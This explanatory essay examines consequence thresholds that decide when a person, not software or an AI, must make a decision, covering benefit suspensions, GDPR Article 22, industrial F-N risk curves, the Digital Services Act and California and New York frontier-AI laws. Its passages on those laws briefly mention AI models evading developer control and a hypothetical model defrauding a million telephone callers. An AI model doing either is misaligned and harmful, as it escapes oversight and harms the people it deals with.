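# How Large Must the Consequences Be Before a Human Has to Decide Instead of an AI?

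## What a consequence threshold is

A consequence threshold is a level of expected effect above which a person with the authority to settle the matter must make or approve the decision. Below it, software can act by itself. Companies, public agencies and legislators use such thresholds to divide work between software and staff. The practice is older than artificial intelligence. For example, a bank may let a branch employee approve loans up to a certain sum and send bigger ones to head office. Software can now make far more decisions below the threshold than an office of clerks could.

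Suppose a benefits office uses software for three jobs: sorting claimants' letters, suspending payments to people who may no longer qualify, and changing the formula that sets everyone's payment. Two of these jobs have close counterparts in Britain. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a November 2025 transparency record, the department's software reads about 25,000 letters and other documents a day and sorts them under themes such as "change of address", so that staff can pass them to the right team. The sorting doesn't affect anyone's benefit.

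Suspending a payment is a weightier decision. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, used airline travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. It opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped the payment at the start of each one. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of those claimants as eligible. These figures come from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, made each suspension, so the case illustrates the consequences of such decisions more than how a machine would make them. The formula change is imaginary, but its scale can be judged from the actual scheme, in which HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for a first child.

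### What there is to measure

These jobs differ in five ways. Severity is how bad the effect is for one affected person, and reach is how many people are affected. Probability is the chance that the decision does harm. Duration is how long the effect lasts, and reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo it. A misfiled letter is usually of little concern on all five. A suspended payment is more severe but affects one family at a time, while a wrong formula may cost each family little but affects every family at once.

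Severity depends on the case as well as the task. The mail that the Department for Work and Pensions sorts includes letters about suicide, domestic violence and financial hardship. The department runs a second tool on the same mail to find these letters, and staff check its list daily. A rule that classed all letter-sorting as trivial would leave them waiting with the rest.

Reversibility is just as hard to define, because reversing a decision may not reverse its effects. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government need not hold a hearing before it stops a worker's disability benefit. The majority ruled this way partly because a worker who won later would receive every missed payment, and partly because disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. It accepted that the wait for a final decision exceeded a year. Justice Brennan wrote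 in dissent that because the benefits stopped, Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and parents and children slept in one bed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* placed "reversible and brief" decisions at one end of its scale and "irreversible and perpetual" ones at the other. Eldridge's case fits neither description, because he could recover the money but not the house.

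The simplest way to combine these quantities is to multiply:

*expected harm = number of decisions × chance of error × harm per error*

Severity, duration and reversibility all enter through the last factor, harm per error. For HMRC's suspensions, the first two factors give 23,794 × 0.59, or about 14,000 eligible families. If each family had one child and waited four weeks, each went without about £108 at the 2026–27 rate, and together they went without about £1.5 million. Both the 59% and the four weeks are uncertain. HMRC had begun to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably made it easier to pass, and it could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. Harm per error is even less certain. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, but it offered compensation only to claimants who could show loss or distress.

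Now suppose that a revision of the formula has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that underpays every family by £1 a week for a year. The mistake would cost families about £359 million, so the expected harm is about £3.6 million. That is more than twice the figure for the suspensions, although no family would lose more than £52 and there is a 99% chance that none would lose anything. The expected harm does not reflect this difference. It is also the same whether one treats the formula as a single decision with a possible harm of £359 million or as 6.9 million payments with a possible harm of £52 each. That choice does matter for a threshold, because almost any threshold would fall between £52 and £359 million.

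### What the line applies to

A decision-level threshold applies either to each decision or to a programme of decisions, meaning all the decisions that one organisation takes with one system for one purpose. The choice greatly changes the size of the consequences measured. Suspending Child Benefit withholds £27.05 a week from a family with one child, while HMRC's whole exercise was planned to save £366 million over five years.

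The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), assesses harm one decision at a time. It advises organisations to choose the degree of human involvement using a grid that plots the probability of harm to an individual or organisation against its severity. One of its examples is Grab, a ride-hailing company whose software makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Grab kept people out of these decisions because a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone and because staff could not check so many. The number of decisions therefore counted only as a reason against human review, whereas in the expected-harm product it would have been a reason for it. The framework does note that some risks appear only at group level, as when a popular stock-picking algorithm sends many investors into the same trade, but its grid has no axis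 for them.

Other rules apply to the system as a whole. Canada's directive on automated decision-making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Officials use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to give the whole automation project one impact level, which determines the safeguards, so nobody has to measure each payment.

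A model-level threshold is even further removed from consequences. It is set on the computing power used to train an AI model, or on the model's measured capabilities, regardless of how anyone uses it. The British letter-sorting software runs on BART, a general language model from Facebook, and you can't tell from BART's size whether it will next be used to sort mail or stop payments. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, instead classify systems mainly by use.

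### What happens above the line

Crossing a consequence threshold can trigger different procedures. The strictest is a human decision, in which a person with authority, information and time settles the outcome. Human oversight is less strict because the software keeps deciding while a person watches and can step in. A right to review, which Eldridge had, lets the decision take effect and allows the affected person to contest it later. A rule may also send the matter to a board or a minister because ordinary staff lack the authority to approve it.

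Organisations can combine these procedures. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) outlines a scheme for banks in which software carries out reversible, low-stakes acts alone and staff check intermediate cases afterwards. A person must approve anything above a threshold before it happens, and the software may not perform certain acts at all. The paper leaves the hard part, calibrating the thresholds, to future work.

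The procedure for handling a case can matter more than where the threshold is set. The Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend payment in every case that its fraud software flagged. By January 2024 it had stopped doing so, the magazine Big Issue reported, and an official told a committee of MPs that feedback from claimants and elected representatives had prompted the change. The software could go on flagging the same cases without immediately stopping anyone's payments. HMRC made a similar change in March 2026, when it began giving families a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

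### Why size should decide who decides

The simplest reason for a threshold is that errors do more harm when the stakes are higher, while a reviewer's time costs about the same. Suppose a check costs *c*, the software errs with probability *p*, the reviewer catches a share *q* of the errors, and each error does harm *h*. A check then prevents *p* × *q* × *h* of harm on average, so checking is worthwhile when *h* is greater than *c* / (*p* × *q*). If a check costs £10, the software errs once in fifty decisions and the reviewer catches half of the errors, the threshold is £1,000. Below that, the office spends more on checking than it saves, and other claimants may lose money as a result. The Supreme Court said in Eldridge's case that money for protecting people who probably do not qualify may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

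This argument is attractive because it yields a number, but that number depends on *p* as much as on *h*. In Eldridge's case, the parties put the rate at which officials reversed benefit decisions anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure covered only claimants who had lost a first reconsideration and appealed again. The low figure was a share of all denials and left out mistakes that the agency had corrected at reconsideration. The threshold changes almost eighteenfold depending on which figure is used. An office that does not know its error rate cannot set its threshold this way, however well it measures the stakes.

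Authority is a separate reason for a human to decide, and it would hold even if software made fewer mistakes than people. A large choice usually sets one group's interests against another's, and the person who answers for it must be someone others can question, overrule or remove. HMRC's suspensions show what can go wrong without such a person. In the pilot, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs of UK employment before opening an enquiry, which removed 12% of the cases. In May 2025 a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff dropped the check from the start of the process, mainly because the temporary staff on the wider rollout could not do it. HMRC had appointed no single senior official to own the exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk. When HMRC brought back a simplified check that autumn, it reinstated 5,327 payments automatically. HMRC says a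 person made every suspension, but the much larger choice that determined how many eligible families would lose income never reached anyone senior enough to make it.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that, as AI systems take more actions and those actions branch, it becomes harder to trace a consequential action back to a human decision-maker. The model is based on assumptions, not on observed organisations, but the concern is practical, and the bank scheme in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* includes a register of responsibilities to address it.

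Size also matters because mistakes must stay correctable. Imagine an action that gains £100 nine times in ten and loses £500 the tenth time. Its expected value is £40, so on a simple calculation it is worth taking. If a person could find out for £5 which case it is, asking first would be worth £85. If someone could also undo the action, including the loss, for £5, acting at once and undoing the bad cases would be worth £89.50, and there would be no point in asking first. The odds and the stakes are the same in both versions, so only the difference in reversibility changes whether the AI should ask before acting.

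*Metis AI* (2026) argues more generally that an irreversible act needs a much higher bar than its expected outcome suggests, because committing to it forfeits something permanently. An AI system that maximises expected utility can apply that higher bar, since the £85 is an expected value too, so the paper goes too far in finding a contradiction for all such systems. The mistake is to compare action only with inaction and leave out the option to wait. *When Not to Automate* (2026) uses a related asymmetry to defend cautious thresholds. In its four examples, an organisation can reverse a choice to keep a human in the role, but it cannot reverse the failure that might follow from automating. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The Supreme Court doubted that the government would ever recover much of what it paid to ineligible people while their hearings were pending.

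### Bright lines, standards and the two errors

Some thresholds are bright lines, which depend on a fixed, checkable fact, such as a sum of money. Others are standards, which need judgement case by case. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, uses both for AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks with some independence. It recommends human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions", which is a standard, and gives as one example a payment "above a predefined amount", which is a bright line.

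In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content is set before people act, from a standard, whose content is set afterwards. This timing matters a good deal for software. A program can easily compare every payment with £1,000 before making it. It can apply "high-stakes" only if someone has already defined the term in a way the program can check, or if the program judges the stakes itself. In the second case, the program decides when to call for a human.

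Any threshold sends some decisions with small consequences to a person needlessly and misses some with large ones, errors that Kaplow discusses as over- and under-inclusiveness. If the threshold is £1,000, a £1,200 transfer between two accounts of the same owner needlessly goes to a person, while a £900 deduction that leaves a tenant unable to pay the rent goes through without review. A standard leads to the same errors whenever the person applying it misjudges a case.

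Another tool at the Department for Work and Pensions scans the messages that claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, write in their online journals, about two million a month. It flags those that suggest a risk of harm so that caseworkers can answer them sooner. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) gives its precision, the share of flags that are correct, as 15.3%, and its recall, the share of risky messages that it flags, as 79.7%. For every 1,000 risky messages, the tool finds about 797, misses about 203, and also flags some 4,400 messages that carry no such risk. A lower cut-off would catch more of the risky messages but also flag more of the others, and a higher one would do the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once would require a better measure of risk.

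## Testing how much one decision matters to one person

The most common legal threshold depends on how seriously a decision affects one person, regardless of how many other people the same software deals with. A decision meets it by changing someone's legal position or affecting them about as seriously. The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data.

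Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, treats this as a ban that an organisation can break even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests a right that someone has to invoke. The ban applies only when there is a decision, software alone takes it, and its effect is legal or similarly significant.

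### What falls under the ban

The GDPR does not define a decision. Its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement, and the Court of Justice concluded that the concept is broad. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the British version of the law from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes conclusions that software reaches by evaluating personal information but excludes the application of a rule that a person has already set. A payment system that accepts some types of card and rejects others therefore makes no decision, because the business chose in advance which cards to accept. A lettings platform does make one if its software weighs an applicant's letting history, ratings from earlier landlords and payment behaviour to determine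 who may rent an expensive property.

This distinction is hard to maintain. People also choose the formula behind a credit score, and software merely applies it, yet regulators treat the score as an evaluation of the person. If staff choose a Child Benefit formula that only adds a fixed weekly sum for each child, and software applies it, then in the ICO's view a mistake in the formula might not count as an automated decision about anyone, even though it would affect every family that receives the benefit.

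According to the ICO, software takes a decision alone if no person is meaningfully involved. To be meaningfully involved, a reviewer must look at the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system, consider the relevant information and have authority to change the outcome. If a clocking-in system records that an employee was repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the record before issuing a warning, the manager has made the decision. Designing the software, checking an occasional sample or giving each case token approval does not count. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably letting software alone take hiring decisions without realising it.

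Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's rights or status, as when an agency grants or refuses a benefit, visa or permit, calculates a tax bill or issues a fine. An effect is similarly significant if it changes someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices as much as a legal effect would. The ICO's examples include freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud, setting a factory worker's pay for each shift from predicted productivity, and using a child's playing habits to keep the child playing a game. The ICO does not count a video service's recommendations as similarly significant, because influencing what someone watches next typically matters much less.

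The guidance sets no threshold in money or time, so the same decision can be significant for one person and not for another. A two-day freeze on a spare account may be a nuisance, while the same freeze on an account that holds the rent could put a tenant in arrears. EU regulators take a similar approach to targeted advertising, which they usually regard as insignificant, but not necessarily when a lender keeps aiming high-interest loans at people it knows to be in financial difficulty. Considering each person's circumstances protects vulnerable people, but it also means that an organisation needs to know something about those circumstances before it can tell whether a decision is significant.

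### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 permits software to make significant decisions alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Software may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

A bank that receives thousands of loan applications a day will find it convenient to let software refuse some of them. EU regulators accept that routine human involvement can be impractical at such volumes, but they do not consider automated decisions "necessary" if a less intrusive method would also work.

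An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights and require measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Organisations must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

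Article 22 therefore requires a human decision only where no exception applies. Where an exception applies, people have a right to review instead, which helps only those who learn of the decision and have time to contest it.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ by the Court of Justice, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to an administrative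 court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The Court said that producing the credit score was itself a decision under Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, described the case as the Court's first opportunity to interpret that article. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling, so the Court had to settle whether a score was a decision and whether it affected the applicant enough. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. It reasoned that a score with such a "determining role" significantly affects the applicant, whoever announces the refusal.

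The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not owe OQ an explanation, because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court saw this as a gap in protection and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another issue the refusal.

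The judgment does not settle how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. A lender that weighs the score against income and savings, and often departs from it, may fall outside the ruling. The finding about refusals also concerned low scores. A high score may not secure a loan, so it is less clear that producing one is a decision about the person scored.

The Court did not outlaw credit scoring. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides an exemption, as the law firm Michalsons explains. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their production.

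In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to her data. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. SCHUFA would now have to follow that procedure if it refused to explain its weights.

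### Versions of the test in 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package that revises several EU technology laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the new necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also seem to have been reluctant, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a Council draft appeared to drop the changes. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the package's separate AI proposal on 7 May 2026, and by June the two proposals had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).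 Article 22 still had its original wording.

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but has since weakened its protection against automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on these decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, keeps almost the same threshold, a legal or similarly significant effect, but removes the general ban on letting software make decisions that meet it. An organisation may now let software make most of these "significant decisions" if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data, and on those that rely on a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes.

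The Act also lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of decision do or do not have a similarly significant effect. A minister could use this power to replace parts of the standard with fixed rules. The Act already sets a higher threshold for police and other law enforcement bodies, because only adverse effects count. For other bodies, a favourable decision, such as granting a visa, can also be significant.

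California and Colorado regulate automated decisions in specified areas of life. California's privacy regulations apply when a business uses automated technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in a "significant decision". The National Law Review lists the areas covered: health care, employment, credit and lending, housing and education. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a decision falls outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, weighs it with other information and has authority to change the result. Consumers can opt out in certain contexts and find out how a business used the technology to make a decision about them. As adopted, the regulations gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply.

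Colorado's law requires less automation than California's before it applies. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a statute that replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that Act took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a "consequential decision". It may therefore apply even when a person makes the final choice. Data Privacy + Cybersecurity Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists areas similar to California's, plus insurance and essential government services.

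The duties that follow, which cover transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, are lighter than those in the 2024 Act. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new statute drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, an AI company, delays it.

With a list, a lender knows that loan refusals count and doesn't have to judge how much each one matters to the applicant. But a list leaves out serious decisions in other areas. Neither state's list covers the ICO's example of a game that manipulates children into playing longer.

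### Grave harm to one person, small harm to many

An individual test works well for a refused visa or a frozen account, where the harm is large and falls on an identifiable person who will usually notice it. Nobody has to collect statistics or prove a pattern. In SCHUFA, one refused applicant was enough. The test also protects people in unusual circumstances, whose losses an average would hide.

Small losses spread over many people do not cross the line. Suppose a phone company's software puts a million people on tariffs that cost £2 a month more than necessary. The software makes each of these decisions alone, but £24 a year rarely changes anyone's circumstances, so none of them crosses the line, although together they cost customers £24 million a year. If software wrongly refused one family housing support, that decision would cross the line. Both Article 22 and the British Act refer to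 the effect on one "data subject", the person whose data the software uses, so neither gives any reason to add the losses together.

The ICO's draft guidance takes some account of scale. It says that similar decisions may affect some people significantly and others hardly at all, and advises organisations that cannot confidently tell the two groups apart to apply the safeguards to everyone. If £24 mattered a lot to even a few customers, the phone company would probably have to offer human intervention to all one million. If it did not matter much to any of them, the guidance would require no safeguards, whatever the total.

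The safeguards also apply to one person at a time. Few customers will contest a loss of £2 a month, and an employee who reviews a complaint will consider that customer's £2, not the £24 million.

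## Counting the people, deaths and money at stake

The phone company that overcharges a million customers by £2 a month stays outside Article 22 because each customer's loss is assessed separately. Under other rules, lawmakers or regulators set a threshold for total deaths, users or dollars, and anyone who exceeds it has extra duties. Safety engineers have used such thresholds for decades to judge how much danger a chemical plant or dam may pose to people living nearby.

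### Plotting deaths against frequency

Engineers summarise the danger from a site in a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. They list the accidents that could happen there and estimate how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. For each number of deaths, *N*, they add up the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill at least *N* people to get *F*. They plot *F* against *N*, usually on logarithmic scales because both quantities vary widely. The curve never rises, since accidents that kill at least 100 people cannot be more frequent than those that kill at least ten.

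A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart:

*F* = *C* / *N*^α

The constant *C* sets how strict the limit is, and α sets how steeply the tolerated frequency falls as deaths rise. The textbook chapter *Flood risk evaluation* gives the Dutch values for an industrial installation as *C* = 0.001 a year and α = 2. Accidents that kill ten or more people may therefore happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

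Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a single point instead of a line. Under HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

Suppose a plant could have two accidents. A leak would kill ten people and happen once in 200,000 years, and a tank rupture would kill 100 and happen once in 2 million years. Together, they mean that accidents killing at least ten people occur about once in 182,000 years, which is within the Dutch limit. Accidents killing at least 100 occur once in 2 million years, which is five times as often as the Dutch limit allows. The plant passes the British test because the rupture, its only accident that kills 50 or more, is 400 times less frequent than the test allows.

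At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than the British one. The practical difference is smaller, because British operators below their limit must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. But *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, describes the variation between regulators as especially wide.

HSE based its number on the risk that people already lived with around the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which it took as a guide to what society would tolerate. This gives the number some support, but it shows only that people had put up with the risk, and many of them may not have known how large it was.

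Crossing the line did not have much effect either. The regulator estimated in the 2000s that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites in Britain exceeded the point. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers these sites, inspectors do not force operators to reduce a risk that is unacceptable only because of the number of people it could kill at once. Operators should take cheap measures voluntarily and may leave bigger ones until they replace the plant. Dutch authorities came to treat their line as a guide, so a local authority could approve a site above it but had to justify doing so.

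The usefulness of either limit depends on the accuracy of the frequencies that people compare with it. Nobody has observed a tank for 2 million years, so the engineer's estimate comes from a model of how valves, welds and operators fail. A small change in the model can change whether a site meets the limit.

### One accident killing 100, or 100 accidents killing one

The leak and the rupture in the example each cause one death every 20,000 years on average, but only the rupture breaks the Dutch limit. If α were 1, an accident that killed ten times as many people would have to be only ten times rarer, and engineers would call the line risk neutral. Squaring *N* adds a penalty for accidents that kill many people at once. Extended down to a single death, the Dutch line would allow an accident that kills one person once every 1,000 years. A risk-neutral line through the same point would allow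 an accident that kills 100 people once every 100,000 years, but the Dutch line allows that only once every 10 million years.

*Flood risk evaluation* attributes the steeper slope to public aversion to large death tolls. Similarly, under guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, British officials should give weight to "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Charles Sturt University's teaching page *Societal fatality risk levels* explains that people accept harm to individuals as a fact of daily life, while a disaster makes the news and causes more concern.

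News coverage is a weak reason to value some deaths more than others. Better reasons are that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, or kill so many people in one village that the survivors cannot keep it going. But these harms depend on the place and the accident, and nothing suggests that they grow with the square of the number of deaths.

The main objection is that a person who dies alone loses as much as a person who dies with 99 others. Suppose the plant's owner can afford either to halve the frequency of leaks or to cut the frequency of ruptures by 40%. Halving the leaks saves more lives on average, but the limit pushes the owner to work on the ruptures. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff went further and argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths should guide policy. They reasoned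 that much of an accident's effect on society comes from what it suggests about future accidents. On this view, a small accident that exposes an unknown danger can matter more than a large one of a familiar kind.

Governments don't apply the penalty consistently either. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, the Dutch government limited how often major industrial hazards could kill groups of people, but set no such limit for floods. It based its flood standards largely on cost-benefit analysis and did not consider loss of life separately.

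### Forty-five million users

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The company must then assess each year the risks its service creates for society, act to reduce them, pay for an independent audit and contribute to the cost of supervision. These duties apply to the company as a whole, and crossing the threshold does not require a person to make any particular decision.

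The threshold is 10% of the EU's population, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). Legislators argued that a service reaching that much of the public can cause harm on a different scale from a smaller one. If the population changes by 5% or more from its 2020 level, the Commission must adjust the number of users. This explains why the threshold is a share of the population, but not why the share is a tenth. The threshold also doesn't account for severity, so a site that sells shoes to 50 million people meets it, while a forum that encourages self-harm among 2 million does not.

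A person counts as a user after seeing a platform's content once in a month, even without an account or a purchase. Companies should count someone only once if that person uses both the website and the app, but this is hard because they often see devices rather than people. Companies publish their own six-month averages, and the Commission can act on these or on other information.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged its designation in court. It sells both its own stock and other sellers' products, and only the sales by others make it a platform under the Act. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* (2025), the Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando argued that only 30 million were exposed to the other sellers' products. In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, sided with the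 Commission. Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando's status as very large online platform under DSA* explains that Zalando could not tell which users had seen the other sellers' products, so the Commission could count all its users.

The court also rejected Zalando's complaint that the term "active recipient" was too vague, as Courthouse News reported. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and that the law applied unevenly without a common counting method. Its complaint has some merit, because the two counts fall on opposite sides of 45 million and there was no agreed method for choosing between them. But the ruling gives companies a reason to keep better records, since a company that cannot separate its users must now expect to count them all.

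Telegram, the messaging service, reports its own user count, and outsiders have little to check it against. In February 2024 it reported 41 million monthly users in the EU. Six months later it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. Telegram counts only the users of features that might make it a platform, such as public channels, and leaves out private messaging. The Commission said it was looking into the numbers.

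OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 41 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the six months to September, well above the legal threshold. The Commission still had to assess whether a chatbot that looks things up and writes an answer is a search engine under a law that predates ChatGPT, and whether to count all of ChatGPT's users or only those who search.

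### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Laws in California and New York set their thresholds for much rarer events. Both apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, identified by the computing power used in training, and the key term in both is "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

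The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then replaced the definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* now has California's 50 people, $1 billion and "single incident". The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's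 *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither the California law nor the New York law requires a developer to stop when a risk reaches these figures. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and how they use the results when deciding whether to release a model. The company still decides whether to release it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They must report some incidents that harm far fewer than 50 people, such as losing control of a model when one person is injured.

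The British criterion for chemical plants also uses 50 deaths, but pairs the number with a frequency. SB 53 and the RAISE Act describe the risk only as "foreseeable and material". One developer might treat a 1% chance of a catastrophe as material and another a one in 10,000 chance, and both could defend their reading.

Few people seem to have defended the figures themselves. The findings at the start of SB 53 explain why the legislature concentrated on the largest developers, but not why it chose 50 people or $1 billion. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used $500 million and "mass casualties", which it did not define. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 used more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and by September the number was 50. New York seems to have adopted 50 for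 consistency with California.

Taken together, the figures equate one casualty with $20 million. That doesn't look absurd, since the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at about $13 million in 2023. But the laws also count serious injuries, and there's no sign that legislators made this comparison.

### What "single incident" leaves out

The July draft of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September the wording was only "a single incident". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators had made to meet opposition. The list includes narrower definitions in general, but not this deletion or the reduction from 100 people to 50. The lower number extends the law to smaller disasters, while the deletion excludes harm that builds up over many events.

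Suppose a company leaves a model to run a telephone sales line alone, and the model tricks a million people out of $2,000 each. The loss is $2 billion, and theft by false pretences is one of the crimes in the definition. Under the July wording, this would almost certainly have counted as a scheme or a course of conduct. Under the final wording, the developer can argue that each call was a separate incident with a loss of $2,000. A prosecutor could reply that the whole fraud was one incident, and neither law defines "incident". The same argument would arise if a model helped poison 60 people in 60 separate attacks.

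The definition excludes ordinary automated decisions, however large the total harm. For example, a model that wrongly denies a billion dollars in benefits has not built a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped control.

### Thirty civilians

Military commanders have used expected civilian deaths to determine who must approve a strike. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians, The New York Times reported that July. Officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes below that number. Marc Garlasco, who led the Pentagon's work on high-value targets at the time, later said the threshold was 30 deaths, so commanders could approve a strike expected to kill 29.

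The threshold moved the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage to someone more senior, whom Congress and the public could more easily hold to account. It did not determine whether a strike was lawful. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but they set no figure, so a strike expected to kill five civilians may be unlawful if the target has little military value.

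Neither account includes a reason for choosing 30. A commander could defend having some threshold, since Rumsfeld could not study every strike in a large air campaign, but the same argument would support ten or 50. Commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold and received approval for all of them, which is hard to interpret. They may have brought forward only strong cases, or changed the weapon or timing of other strikes to reduce the expected deaths. Senior review may also have been a formality.

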